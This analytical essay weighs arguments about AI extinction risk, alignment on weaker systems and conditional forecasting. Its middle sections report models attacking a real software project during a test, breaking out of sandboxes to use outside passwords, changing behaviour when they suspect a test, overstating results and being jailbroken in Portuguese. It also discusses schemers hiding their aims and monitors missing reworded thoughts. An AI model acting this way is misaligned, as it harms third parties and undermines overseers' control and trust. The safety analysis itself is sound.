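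Nuclear weapons are the usual example of rivals controlling a dangerous technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, most countries promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) found that a similar bargain, in which the country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it, can sometimes sustain itself. Such a bargain would raise the payoff from stopping in the worked game.

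Chips, like nuclear material, are controlled by few suppliers. Yudkowsky accepts that a narrow supply chain might make AI easier to control, and notes that nuclear weapons were easier to control because many countries could not mine uranium and centrifuges remained hard to build. But the gains from AI grow with its power, and nobody knows how powerful it can get before it becomes dangerous, as in his comparison of AI to a nuclear device that produces gold. Better software can also make the same hardware far more capable.

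Rising gains could prevent an agreement even as the danger grows. In the worked game, two developers who put the risk at 25% can keep an agreement to stop. Suppose the next generation of AI raises the risk to 40% but doubles the prize for racing alone to 20. Racing alone now has an expected value of 20 × 0.6 − 20 × 0.4 = 4, which is more than the 3 from stopping together, so the agreement fails. Because nobody has established where the danger begins, each developer can also convince itself that one more step will be safe. Cappelen and colleagues similarly argue that a ban would have a fuzzy line between permitted and forbidden AI.

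Better algorithms would gradually weaken a limit on chips. If they halved the computing power needed to train a given system every year, a system that needs 32 times the legal limit today would fall within the limit in five years. Governments could tighten the limit regularly or restrict research on algorithms as well. Much of that research needs only a small number of chips, so inspectors would find it much harder to detect than a data centre.

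A halt by the leading companies would also have to include the developers just behind them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two countries but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also take part. If five rivals each have an independent 80% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all five do is 33%. That is less than the 38% confidence a developer needs in the worked game, even when the risk is 40%.

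The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the leaders. If the leaders stopped and the developers of these models kept going, they could reach the same point within about a year, although they might take longer without the leaders' discoveries to copy. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so any agreement would have to stop developers from publishing dangerous models, including developers who had never been close to winning the race.

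## Whether safety methods can be learned on weaker systems first

A race to build superintelligence would be much less dangerous if developers could learn how to align it by practising on weaker systems. Many AI safety researchers hope to do this. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI improves gradually, so developers build many fairly capable systems before anyone builds a superintelligence.
2. The problems that would make a superintelligence dangerous show up in these weaker systems.
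3. Researchers, helped by AI tools, fix the problems while the systems are still too weak to cause a catastrophe.
4. The fixes still work on the next system, and on the one after that.

Each step can fail even if the other three hold. If AI suddenly automated AI research and made ten years of progress in a month, there would be few intermediate systems to study. Even if progress were gradual, the systems could hide their aims until they were able to act on them. Researchers could also identify a problem without knowing how to solve it, just as doctors can diagnose many diseases they cannot cure. And a fix could work on ten models in a row, then fail on the eleventh because it is the first with a realistic chance of taking over.

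The fourth step has to succeed repeatedly. If a fix has a 90% chance of carrying over from each system to the next, its chance of carrying over ten times is only about 35% (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). But researchers can repair a method that fails visibly and harmlessly. If only the last two systems are powerful enough for a failure to be final, and researchers repair every earlier failure, the chance of success rises to 81% (0.9² = 0.81). The chance of success therefore depends heavily on how many of the failures come early.

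### Whether gradual progress gives people more than one chance

Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test". In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of their book for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier objected that this depends on a fast takeoff, in which AI jumps from below human ability to far above it at most intellectual tasks. Collier thought the book barely defended this assumption. Yudkowsky had once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the abilities of a village idiot and those of Einstein, but it had already spent years there. If progress is continuous, Collier argued, "it follows that we'll have more than one shot at the goal."

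The alignment researcher Max Harms replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that people could have only one chance however slowly AI improves. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have only just noticed. Engineers have learned a lot from launching many spacecraft, which would help them deflect it, but they get only one attempt, because everyone dies if it fails. Similarly, studying weaker AI gives people practice on related and probably easier problems. If a weak system tries to take over and fails, researchers learn something, but they still have no experience with a system strong enough to succeed.

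Harms also suggests that a system with no chance of taking over might not think about doing so, since the thought would be useless to it. The first dangerous system might then be the first to scheme seriously. Harms is unsure whether this will happen, and agrees that a long, slow period of study would help. Harms reads Yudkowsky as saying that present alignment work is insufficient, not that it is irrelevant.

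In a comment on the post, Clara Collier conceded that she had used the wrong term for the kind of jump the book requires, but questioned whether every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. Inventing a new biological weapon, for example, might take many slow experiments even for a very clever inventor. Collier expects a wide range of ability in which AI surpasses human experts but cannot defeat everyone, and thinks the outcome there depends on how people and other AI systems respond. She claimed only that gradual progress gives people a chance the book fails to rule out, not that it makes them safe.

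Harms and Collier are partly counting different things. Harms counts attempts to align a system that can take over, and by definition there is no second attempt if the first goes badly wrong. Collier counts attempts to align superhuman systems, and there could be several of those if most superhuman systems cannot take over.

Suppose developers build five misaligned systems in turn, each of which tries to take over, with chances of success of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 90%. If people learn nothing from the failures, they have about a 4% chance of surviving all five attempts. If they decide to stop or learn how to fix the problem after the first three, their chance of survival is about 75%.

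This example favours Collier because it assumes the weak systems don't wait for a stronger one before making an attempt. If they all behaved well until the fifth system was ready, people would face a single attempt with a 90% chance of success, as Harms fears. Better computer security and tighter controls on biological laboratories would make every attempt less likely to succeed, which would give people more systems to learn from.

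### Whether a system that could take over is a different case

In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI people can test without any danger of dying is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. They suggest that trusting alignment methods because they worked on weaker systems is like expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. Kraus replies that they do not make clear why they expect such a sharp divide between the two kinds of system. They may be assuming that machine intelligence will leap ahead after some threshold, as human intelligence did once our ancestors' brains had grown several times larger. Kraus thinks such a leap is far from certain, and that without it developers could keep improving their methods one system at a time.

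The forum post *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* collects comments from several reviewers who also ask why developers could not adjust a system's alignment as they went along if each system were only slightly more capable than the last. "FOOM" is slang for an explosive rise in AI ability.

One possible answer is that a system's opportunities can change abruptly even while its abilities grow smoothly. A bank clerk who has been honest for years under supervision still faces a new test on the first night alone in the vault. Similarly, a model only 5% better than its predecessor might be the first that could get away with a takeover. But many clerks are honest when alone in the vault too, so the fact that a system faces a new test does not show that it will fail.

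Yudkowsky and Soares also give examples of safeguards failing in new conditions. In late 2022, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024, users could still get around this training by asking in Portuguese. A more capable system might start to think in terms that its monitors do not detect. The book describes a hypothetical alarm that detects thoughts about gods throwing lightning, in English or in Spanish, but misses thoughts about the same subject in terms of electricity and air pressure.

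A commenter who debated Collier found these examples compelling, reasoning that people who have been wrong about their safeguards so often will probably be wrong again. Collier answered that many safeguards have worked, and that calling safeguards "shallow" and AI abilities "deep" makes failure sound inevitable without giving evidence. The Portuguese example supports both sides. The training failed to carry over even from one language to another, a much smaller change than from a chatbot to a superintelligence. But nobody died, and companies could find the gap and train their models in more languages.

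### Apollo 1 and learning from failure

On January 27, 1967, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three crew members of Apollo 1, an early spacecraft in the American programme to reach the Moon. Engineers traced the probable cause to a silver-plated copper wire that ran close to a leak-prone cooling line. A door had rubbed away the wire's insulation. The pure oxygen in the cabin made the fire worse, and the pressure inside kept the crew from opening the hatch. NASA changed its designs, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded.

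In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use this case to argue that people learn from a failure only if they already understand the system well enough to find what went wrong. NASA's engineers understood every component, and their rocket was close to working. Alchemists watched their colleagues go mad but did not know that mercury was poisoning them, so they did not know what to change. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies are closer to the alchemists. Their example is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. Companies had still not eliminated it months after widely reported cases in which it contributed to psychosis and suicide.

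People can sometimes fix things without understanding them. Experience showed that aspirin relieved pain, so doctors prescribed it for about seventy years before anyone worked out in 1971 how it did so. Developers can similarly find by experiment that one kind of training produces fewer lies than another. But this only works if the test resembles later use, and an AI model, unlike a headache, may behave differently because it recognises a test.

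Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and the investigation that followed shows how much researchers can now find out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of the institute's 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test and studied the model's reasoning in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

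Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model repeatedly gave bad reasons for attacking, a pattern that developers can now look for. But they did not establish whether those reasons caused the attacks or merely excused them. They warn that invalid justifications could make misbehaviour harder to monitor and analyse.

### What changed from one model to the next

The best recent evidence for learning on weaker systems comes from Anthropic's sandbox tests. Anthropic gives a model a routine task in a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what the model can reach, but deliberately weakens the sandbox and leaves something outside that would help with the task. Claude Mythos 5 used passwords, files or similar resources from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, released about five months later, did so in 3.1% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting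 and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Another recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, did so in 3.3%.

Mythos 5.2 was also more capable than Mythos 5, so in this case greater ability did not bring more misbehaviour. However, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes tests of this kind in which recent Claude models still reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, although they then misbehaved much less often than earlier models.

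But the models have also become better at noticing tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures that Anthropic obtained by looking at signals inside its models. Mythos 5.2 appeared to recognise a test and let this affect a substantive choice in 43% of audits, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. In separate tests described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment test.

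Suppose Mythos 5.2 always behaves well when it suspects a test. If it suspected one in 43% of the sandbox scenarios, its overall rate of 3.1% would imply a rate of about 5% in the others (0.031 ÷ 0.57), still far below Mythos 5's 39%. If it suspected one in 96% of them, the implied rate in the others would be about 78% (0.031 ÷ 0.04), far worse than Mythos 5. The awareness figures come from other tests, so neither result is an estimate of how the model behaves, but the same overall rate could come from a model that behaves much better than Mythos 5 when it doesn't suspect a test or from one that behaves much worse.

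Awareness of being tested can also make behaviour worse. Mythos 5 often attacked after convincing itself that its targets were simulated, so a model that suspects a test may take fewer precautions because it thinks nothing is at stake. As cheema points out, Anthropic has published few or no estimates of whether awareness makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of testing explains why newer models did better in the recreated incident.

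Tests of safeguards against misuse depend less on a model's honesty, because people attack the safeguards and see how long they hold. The British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) reports that the institute's testers needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules and several hours for a later model, about 40 times as long. They still broke the safeguards of every system they tested. These tests measured how well a model resists harmful instructions from people, so they do not show what the model would do on its own initiative.

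AI companies already rely on the idea that lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues partly from experience with its earlier models that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in its current ones. The company acknowledges that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger, and that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. Experience with weaker systems has also taught the company that it had been too confident. In August it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

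### Using AI to do the safety research

AI may help researchers find some of the fixes. Kraus considers using AI to speed up alignment research perhaps the most important reason for optimism. With AI's help, the amount of research could grow along with the difficulty of the problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that AI could help people look inside models, but they argue that seeing a problem is not the same as fixing it. They also think that an AI able to solve alignment by itself would already be too intelligent to trust. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* quotes part of their reasoning, which is that the solution would probably require a much deeper understanding of intelligence, and human scientists have made only a little progress on that in seventy years. They also claim that people cannot tell which proposed solutions are right.

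Alignment methods are harder to check than mathematical proofs. When AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, nobody had to trust it because a computer could check every step, but no program can check whether a method will align a superintelligence. Researchers can still check some smaller results. For instance, they could secretly train a weak model to pursue a hidden goal and see whether an AI-designed tool finds it. Kraus thinks it is hard to rule out that AI will soon be capable enough to produce useful ideas and aligned enough not to kill anyone while doing so. That seems right, but useful ideas would still be far from a complete solution.

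Recent tests of how well AI does research have had mixed results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Claude planned the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent carried out the work. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of the 24 human experts in the study. By the paper's measure, AI has doubled its efficiency about every three months since December 2025.

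In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI set a harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asking models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and that the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 also overstated their results in their write-ups, which is a particular problem for alignment research, where people may have no independent way to check a conclusion.

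Choosing good experiments is evidently only part of a researcher's job. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) says the model that beat the experts in *TasteVal* is still far from able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers. METR (2026) found Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with verifiable results, but thought the newer model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

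Progress on verifiable tasks may help developers make AI more capable sooner than it helps them make AI safe, because developers can tell at once from a test score whether a model has become better at programming. Suppose that, at today's pace, superintelligence is five years away and the research needed to align it would take ten. If AI triples the speed of both capabilities work and alignment research, superintelligence arrives after 20 months and the alignment research still finishes too late, after 40. If AI instead doubles the speed of capabilities work and makes alignment research six times as fast, superintelligence arrives after 30 months and the alignment research takes only 20. AI assistance solves this timing problem only if it helps safety research considerably more than capabilities research, or if developers choose to use more of it for safety.

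### How much time there is between systems

Gradual progress is less useful if it is also very fast. In November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The usual relationship between loss and the resources used for training would have suggested a slowdown.

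At seven times the speed, an improvement that used to take four years takes about seven months. METR's result weakens the argument that gradual progress gives people plenty of time, although it is not evidence of the kind of leap that Kraus doubts, since loss can fall quickly without jumping. Researchers might still see every intermediate system but have only weeks to study each one. However, the result concerns predictions of OpenAI's own computer code, and better predictions do not translate directly into a greater ability to plan or deceive.

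AI progress is likely to accelerate further if AI takes over AI research. The philosopher Will MacAskill's best guess in 2025 was that full automation would produce three to five years of progress in one year. Developers who previously had a year to study each generation of models would then have about two and a half to four months. He put the chance of a much larger acceleration at 10 to 20%.

### Many partial measures

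MacAskill is nevertheless more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares. He reviewed their book, Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied, MacAskill answered him, and Harms later commented on the exchange. MacAskill considers the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, meaning something like 1 to 40%. He thinks people should respond with many measures that each reduce the risk a little, including technical research, government oversight and ways of slowing down the period in which AI automates its own development. He thinks many of these measures would be fairly easy.

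Bensinger objected that this optimism requires several things to go well together, and that it is hard to be more than 90% confident that all of them will, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill answered that the book does not argue for a 10% chance of ruin. He added that if present alignment work is merely insufficient, as the book's defenders say, they still have to explain why they are so sure it would remain insufficient with help from advanced AI, extra time, and perhaps even mutually beneficial deals with misaligned systems.

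A reader turned this question around, asking why anyone should be confident enough in such a combination to do without a worldwide halt, and doubted that the easier measures would bring the risk below 50%. Both questions are fair, because they concern different claims. Showing that only a halt could help requires showing that every combination of other measures would fail, while showing that a halt is unnecessary requires finding a combination that would make the risk acceptably low. A 10% chance that everyone dies is hard to call acceptable. MacAskill thinks the option of slowing AI development would be extremely valuable, and he does not claim that a halt is unnecessary.

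Partial measures achieve less if they all fail for the same reason. If the risk is 40% and five measures each remove a fifth of whatever risk remains, they reduce it to about 13%. But if half of the original risk comes from systems able to deceive everyone who tests them, and all five measures rely on such tests, they reduce only the other half, and the total is still about 27%. A limit on computing power does not depend on whether a model behaves honestly during a test, so adding one would probably do more good than adding a sixth measure that relies on tests.

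## What a claim about changed conditions must specify

MacAskill is hopeful about a combination of partial measures, and his critics doubt it would be enough. To settle this, they would have to say which measures they mean, who would adopt them and how far each would lower the risk. The more general reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, that things will be different by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, needs the same details.

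Things will certainly be different. In December 2024, California had no law on the catastrophic risks of advanced AI, and no AI system had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Two years later, both had changed. But things would be different in almost any future, including one in which everyone dies, so the reply gives no reason to expect a good outcome. Kraus made a more definite forecast, that a world with an AI as capable as Sable would test and regulate it. That forecast is still hard to mark right or wrong, because Kraus did not say how much regulation would count.

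Assigning a probability to a vague claim does not make the claim specific. In 2022, a prediction market gave a 7% chance that some prominent event would lead mainstream AI researchers to take the risk more seriously by 2028. Traders could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether this had happened.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI from Lex Fridman's podcast into premises and conclusions. About 76% of the 1,943 conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise. Speakers left about a third of their causal claims unstated, but only 5% of their forecasts. One speaker, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argued that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough in history. This claim about changed conditions does not specify who would build a countermeasure to a misaligned superintelligence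 or whether they would finish in time.

### Five items

People can assess a claim about changed conditions if it specifies

1. the event that triggers the change
2. who acts
3. what they do
4. by when they do it, relative to the point of no return
5. how much the risk falls as a result.

Leaving out even one item can make a claim impossible to judge. For example, the claim that governments will restrict dangerous virus research after a pandemic has no deadline, so whether it came true depends on when it is judged. Soares could fairly call it false in 2022. By the end of July 2026 it was partly true, because the United States had prohibited federal funding for the riskiest experiments.

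Some changes happen without a dramatic event. For example, safety methods might improve every year. In that case, the first item can be a measurement, such as the share of hidden goals that researchers find with their tools in models deliberately trained to have them.

### "A serious accident will wake governments up"

This sentence is probably the most common expression of the hope that conditions will change. The table shows one way to make it precise, using invented figures.

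| Item | What the sentence leaves open | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | How serious the accident is, and whether AI caused it | By the end of 2028, an AI system unintentionally causes at least 1,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage within a year, and an official inquiry finds that this would not have happened without AI |
| Who acts | Which governments | The United States and China |
| What they do | What waking up involves | Both forbid any training run that uses more computing power than the largest one before the accident, and admit joint inspectors to every data centre that draws over 50 megawatts |
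| By when | Whether they act in time | The limit is in force within 18 months of the accident, and before any developer has fully automated its AI research |
| Fall in risk | Whether acting helps | After such an accident, the chance of human extinction by 2050 is 20% with the limit and 40% without it |

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, asked AI experts which events would change their estimates of extinction risk. The researchers then turned the answers into questions with definite criteria. Several were about harmful accidents, with thresholds that ranged from 100 deaths to more than a million. Two people who agree that a serious accident would alert governments to the risk could therefore be thinking of events whose death tolls differ ten-thousandfold.

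The response to an accident is even harder to specify than the accident itself. One expert imagined an AI disaster that led to very strong coordination between the United States, China and other countries, with a team experienced in existential risk in charge. In the final question, forecasters had to say whether an intergovernmental body for AI standards would exist by 2050, with both countries as members, leaders who understood existential risk and a budget of at least $20 million. The question left out the disaster, so a "yes" would not show that an accident had prompted anyone to act. The minimum budget was also only about a quarter of the 2020 budget of the international body that verifies the chemical weapons ban.

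Another of the institute's questions covers both an accident and the response to it. It requires that AI unintentionally kill more than a million people within a year, and that a panel of experts then conclude within two years that the world's response has cut the chance of a similar incident over the following three years by less than 10%. The question specifies a trigger, a deadline and a measure of success, but it names no government and measures only protection against a similar accident. If hospital AI caused the accident, governments could make it much safer, and so pass this test, while companies kept racing to build superintelligence.

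In a third question, a second accident counts as the sign of a poor response. The condition is met if AI kills at least 200 people or does $2 billion in damage, and something similar happens at least two years later. This is easy to check, but the outcome depends heavily on luck. A government could cut the risk by 90% and still suffer a second accident, or do nothing and avoid one.

Many people who like the original sentence would probably reject the version in the table as too demanding. They might drop China, allow five years or accept a law that only requires companies to report incidents. Each change makes the response more likely but makes it harder to defend the claim that the response would halve the risk. The original sentence sounds likely and reassuring because a listener can imagine a weak response when judging whether it will happen and a strong one when judging whether it would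 help.

Even someone who accepts the table has to replace the word "will" with a probability. If such an accident has a 30% chance of happening, and the limit then has a 15% chance of following in time, the limit would come about this way in fewer than 5% of possible futures. This possibility would lower the overall risk by less than one percentage point. Someone who disagrees would have to say which figure is wrong.

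A precise claim can also mislead. If the deadline is 18 months, a limit that took effect after 19 would fail the test, although it might be nearly as useful as one that met the deadline. McCaslin's team tried to catch such problems by listing cases in which the answer to a proposed question would be misleading. Forecasters can also judge several versions of a claim, with different thresholds and deadlines, so that less depends on any one of them.

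### Why advice would count for more later

The rewritten claim also needs a reason to expect governments to do after an AI accident what they did not do after other shocks. Soares asked for such a reason in 2022, questioning why good advice would have more influence in 2041 than in 2021.

The best answer Soares had heard was that people worried about catastrophic risks had begun advising governments only a few years earlier, and that many of them would hold senior posts in twenty years. Soares had some sympathy for this argument but doubted that good advisers make much difference, and he wanted a way to test the idea.

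A more definite version would give a number of people, the posts they will hold and a date. It would also name a contested decision they must win first, such as forcing a leading company to withhold a profitable model, because holding a post is weak evidence of influence if the holder always loses such disputes.

The seniority argument also depends on how much time is left. An adviser who was 30 in 2021 will be 50 in 2041, but only 39 in 2030. If superintelligence arrives around 2030, as some forecasters expect, most of the promotions will come too late, and optimists would need a faster mechanism, such as worried voters or an agency that already has the power to stop a release. Pessimists who assume that advice will count for as little in 2030 as it did in 2021 are also making a forecast they must defend, since several of these faster mechanisms had begun to develop by the end of 2026.

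### When warnings accompany danger

The two risk figures in the table may not show what the limit achieves, although that is their purpose, because a condition can accompany a lower risk without causing it. A helpful event can even accompany a higher risk.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical of the danger to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the concerned group's median estimate was 32% if a warning shot occurred by 2030 and 22% if none did. Taken alone, these figures could suggest that warning shots raise the risk.

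They could still be useful. Suppose there is a 30% chance that alignment is hard and a 70% chance that it is easy, and that a warning always cuts the risk by a third:

| | Alignment is hard | Alignment is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a warning | 50% | 10% |
| Risk without a warning | 60% | 6% |
| Risk with a warning | 40% | 4% |

If a warning occurs, the chance that alignment is hard rises from 30% to 68%, and the overall risk is 29%. If no warning occurs, that chance falls to 19%, and the overall risk is 16%. Warnings are most common where alignment is hard, so worlds with warnings are more dangerous on average, even though the warning lowers the risk in every one of them.

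The same problem can make a measure look more effective than it is. The concerned group put the risk at 9% if countries enforced an international pause of at least six months in AI research by 2030, and at about 22% if they did not. The extra time might explain some of this difference. But countries that can agree on a pause probably trust each other more and take the danger more seriously, which would lower the risk even without a pause.

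Sometimes the two influences work against each other. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a new AI law might reduce the risk, while its passage might be a sign that AI had become alarming. The concerned group's median estimate was 21% whether or not the American government required testing before release. Its members may have thought that the tests were useless, or that the benefit and the bad sign cancelled out.

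This qualifies the advice in *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, which recommends conditional forecasts partly because they show decision-makers how much their actions could change the risk. The forecasts show this only if forecasters separate the effect of an action from what it reveals about existing conditions. One way is to imagine two worlds that are identical until a close Senate vote. In one, the SAFE AI Act passes by a single vote, and in the other it fails because a supporter misses a flight. Any difference in risk must come from the law and its consequences, since the level of public alarm before the vote was the same in both worlds.

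### Dating the point of no return

The fourth item requires a deadline, but nobody knows when the point of no return will come, and people might not recognise it even afterwards. The claim that it has already passed is as hard to refute as the claim that there is plenty of time.

When the date of the point of no return is unknown, the best substitute is a range of dates with probabilities, which lets a forecaster estimate how much a delay matters. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that this point will have passed by the end of 2028 and a 60% chance by the end of 2030. A limit that takes effect at the end of 2028 then has a 70% chance of being in time, and one that takes effect two years later has a 40% chance.

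Larger accidents are more likely to frighten governments, but they may also require more capable systems, which will arrive later. One researcher said that only an AI taking control of a data centre would change their mind about the danger, and by then it might be too late to do much about it.

An observable event can also stand in for the point of no return, as the full automation of AI research does in the table. This makes the deadline possible to check, but the event might come after the real point of no return. Fixed dates caused a related problem in the institute's interviews. The researchers had planned to discuss signs of danger that might appear by 2030, 2050 and 2070, but these years did not suit experts who expected rapid progress, so the researchers began letting experts choose their own.

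### Forecasts that survivors cannot score

Forecasters usually judge their accuracy by comparing their forecasts with what happened. One common method gives a penalty of (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over many ordinary events, forecasters do best by reporting what they really believe.

The method fails for human extinction because nobody would be left to record *x* = 1. Any forecast that gets scored is therefore scored with *x* = 0, so a forecaster who said 30% gets a penalty of 0.09 and one who said 0% gets none. The lowest forecast always scores best, even if the true risk was 90%.

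It can take a very long time to show that a pessimistic forecast is wrong. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened some of the institute's questions to the public on a forecasting website, in a series that closes on July 1, 2100. Yudkowsky and Soares set no date for their forecast, so it could remain open indefinitely if nobody builds a superintelligence. In the institute's 2023 experiment, one kind of catastrophe was a fall in the world's population to below a million for at least a million years, which no participant will live long enough to check.

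People can score the earlier steps in an argument. If an accident meets the threshold in the table, they can check 18 months later whether the two governments have imposed the limit, but without such an accident they cannot score a forecast of how governments would have responded. They can never test both risk figures, because one assumes the limit is in place and the other assumes it is not.

### The same test for pessimists

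Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis is about superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". To make that phrase precise, they would have to say what change would put a system outside that description, who would decide whether the change had happened, and how high the risk would be afterwards.

The clause covers understanding as well as techniques, so on Raemon's narrow reading it would not apply to a superintelligence built after a large enough advance in interpretability, even if developers still grew their models as they do today. If Yudkowsky and Soares think such a system would kill everyone anyway, the words about understanding add nothing to their claim. If they think it might not, they agree with some optimists more than they appear to.

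The questions McCaslin and colleagues collected include several possible thresholds. A modest one is that researchers can predictably change a chosen behaviour of a large language model by directly altering its internal workings. A harder one is that they understand the parts of a leading language model as well as they understand those of older image-recognition networks. The hardest is that a panel of alignment researchers sees no substantial alignment problems in a new method and expects none to arise as developers scale it up.

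The modest threshold is too low for either side to rely on, because a model with one corrected behaviour could still be dangerous. The hardest threshold is too high, because a pessimist who accepts nothing less is treating "unlike current techniques" as a synonym for "safe". The thesis then becomes true almost by definition, since it amounts to saying that unsafe methods are unsafe. It is informative only if researchers can tell whether a method meets the threshold without first knowing whether the method is safe.

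Another question avoids the phrase. In 2030, the institute would ask the heads of safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the non-profit ARC how likely extinction would be within 20 years if someone trained a highly capable AI that day with existing techniques. The expert who suggested the question wanted to know whether they would say 95%, but the question writers set the threshold at a median above 50%. Because "existing" would mean the methods of 2030, nobody has to decide how closely these resemble the methods of 2025. Asking every year would show whether the estimates fall as methods improve, which optimists expect. But three of the four organisations build advanced AI, so the estimates might also fall because worried people had resigned.

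Pessimistic claims about politics also need to be specific. The heading "Humanity isn't great at responding to shocks", from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, specifies no shock, no government and no standard for a good response. That makes it as hard to test as the claim that a serious accident will make governments take the risks seriously.

### What conditional forecasts can add

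A conditional forecast is an estimate of how likely one thing is if another happens. Asking for such forecasts makes people reveal assumptions that don't show in an overall estimate. Two people might both put the risk at 20%, one because they expect strong regulation of a very dangerous technology, and the other because they expect no regulation of a fairly safe one.

The institute tried to do this systematically with conditional trees. From May 2022 to October 2023, researchers interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change the estimate. The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters and 11 experts later estimated how likely some of these events were and how likely extinction would be if they happened.

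Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by how much the answer should change a forecast, weighting each possible answer by its probability. In their example, a forecaster puts the risk at 20% and sees a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. The estimate would rise to 28% if this happened and fall to about 16% if it did not. A question with a larger possible effect can be less useful if one answer is nearly certain. By this measure, the interview questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular questions from forecasting websites.

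Averages from such small groups can mislead. One question was whether AI systems would, by 2030, shut large numbers of people out of things such as voting, travel or their own money. On average, the superforecasters said this would multiply the risk of extinction by 13. But almost all of that increase came from one person, who thought the event very unlikely but would have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The other seven would, on average, hardly have changed their estimates.

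Forecasters can also interpret the same condition differently. When they imagined that no aligned, human-level AI existed by 2070, experts became more worried, while superforecasters became slightly less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters assumed nobody had built human-level AI at all. The experts may have pictured a dangerous one.

In the 2023 experiment, the two groups debated for eight weeks, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed. Learning the answer to the best question about events before 2030 would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

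The most relevant result for changed conditions comes from the six members of the concerned group who lowered their estimates. Three of them cited growing attention to AI among politicians and the public as a reason. One went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, and admitted, "I did not really include this as part of my original model". This person had thought a great deal about AI risk and had still made the omission Schubert warned about.

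The experiment also shows how unstable conditional estimates are. The concerned group twice estimated the risk with and without a series of increasingly deadly AI disasters. In forecasts that took about ten minutes, the median risk was 37% if the disasters happened and 23% if they did not. In forecasts that took about an hour, it was 17% if they happened and still 23% if they did not, so the disasters now lowered the estimate instead of raising it. Perhaps people gave more weight to how governments would respond when they had more time, but the group had 11 people, so the change may also have been chance.

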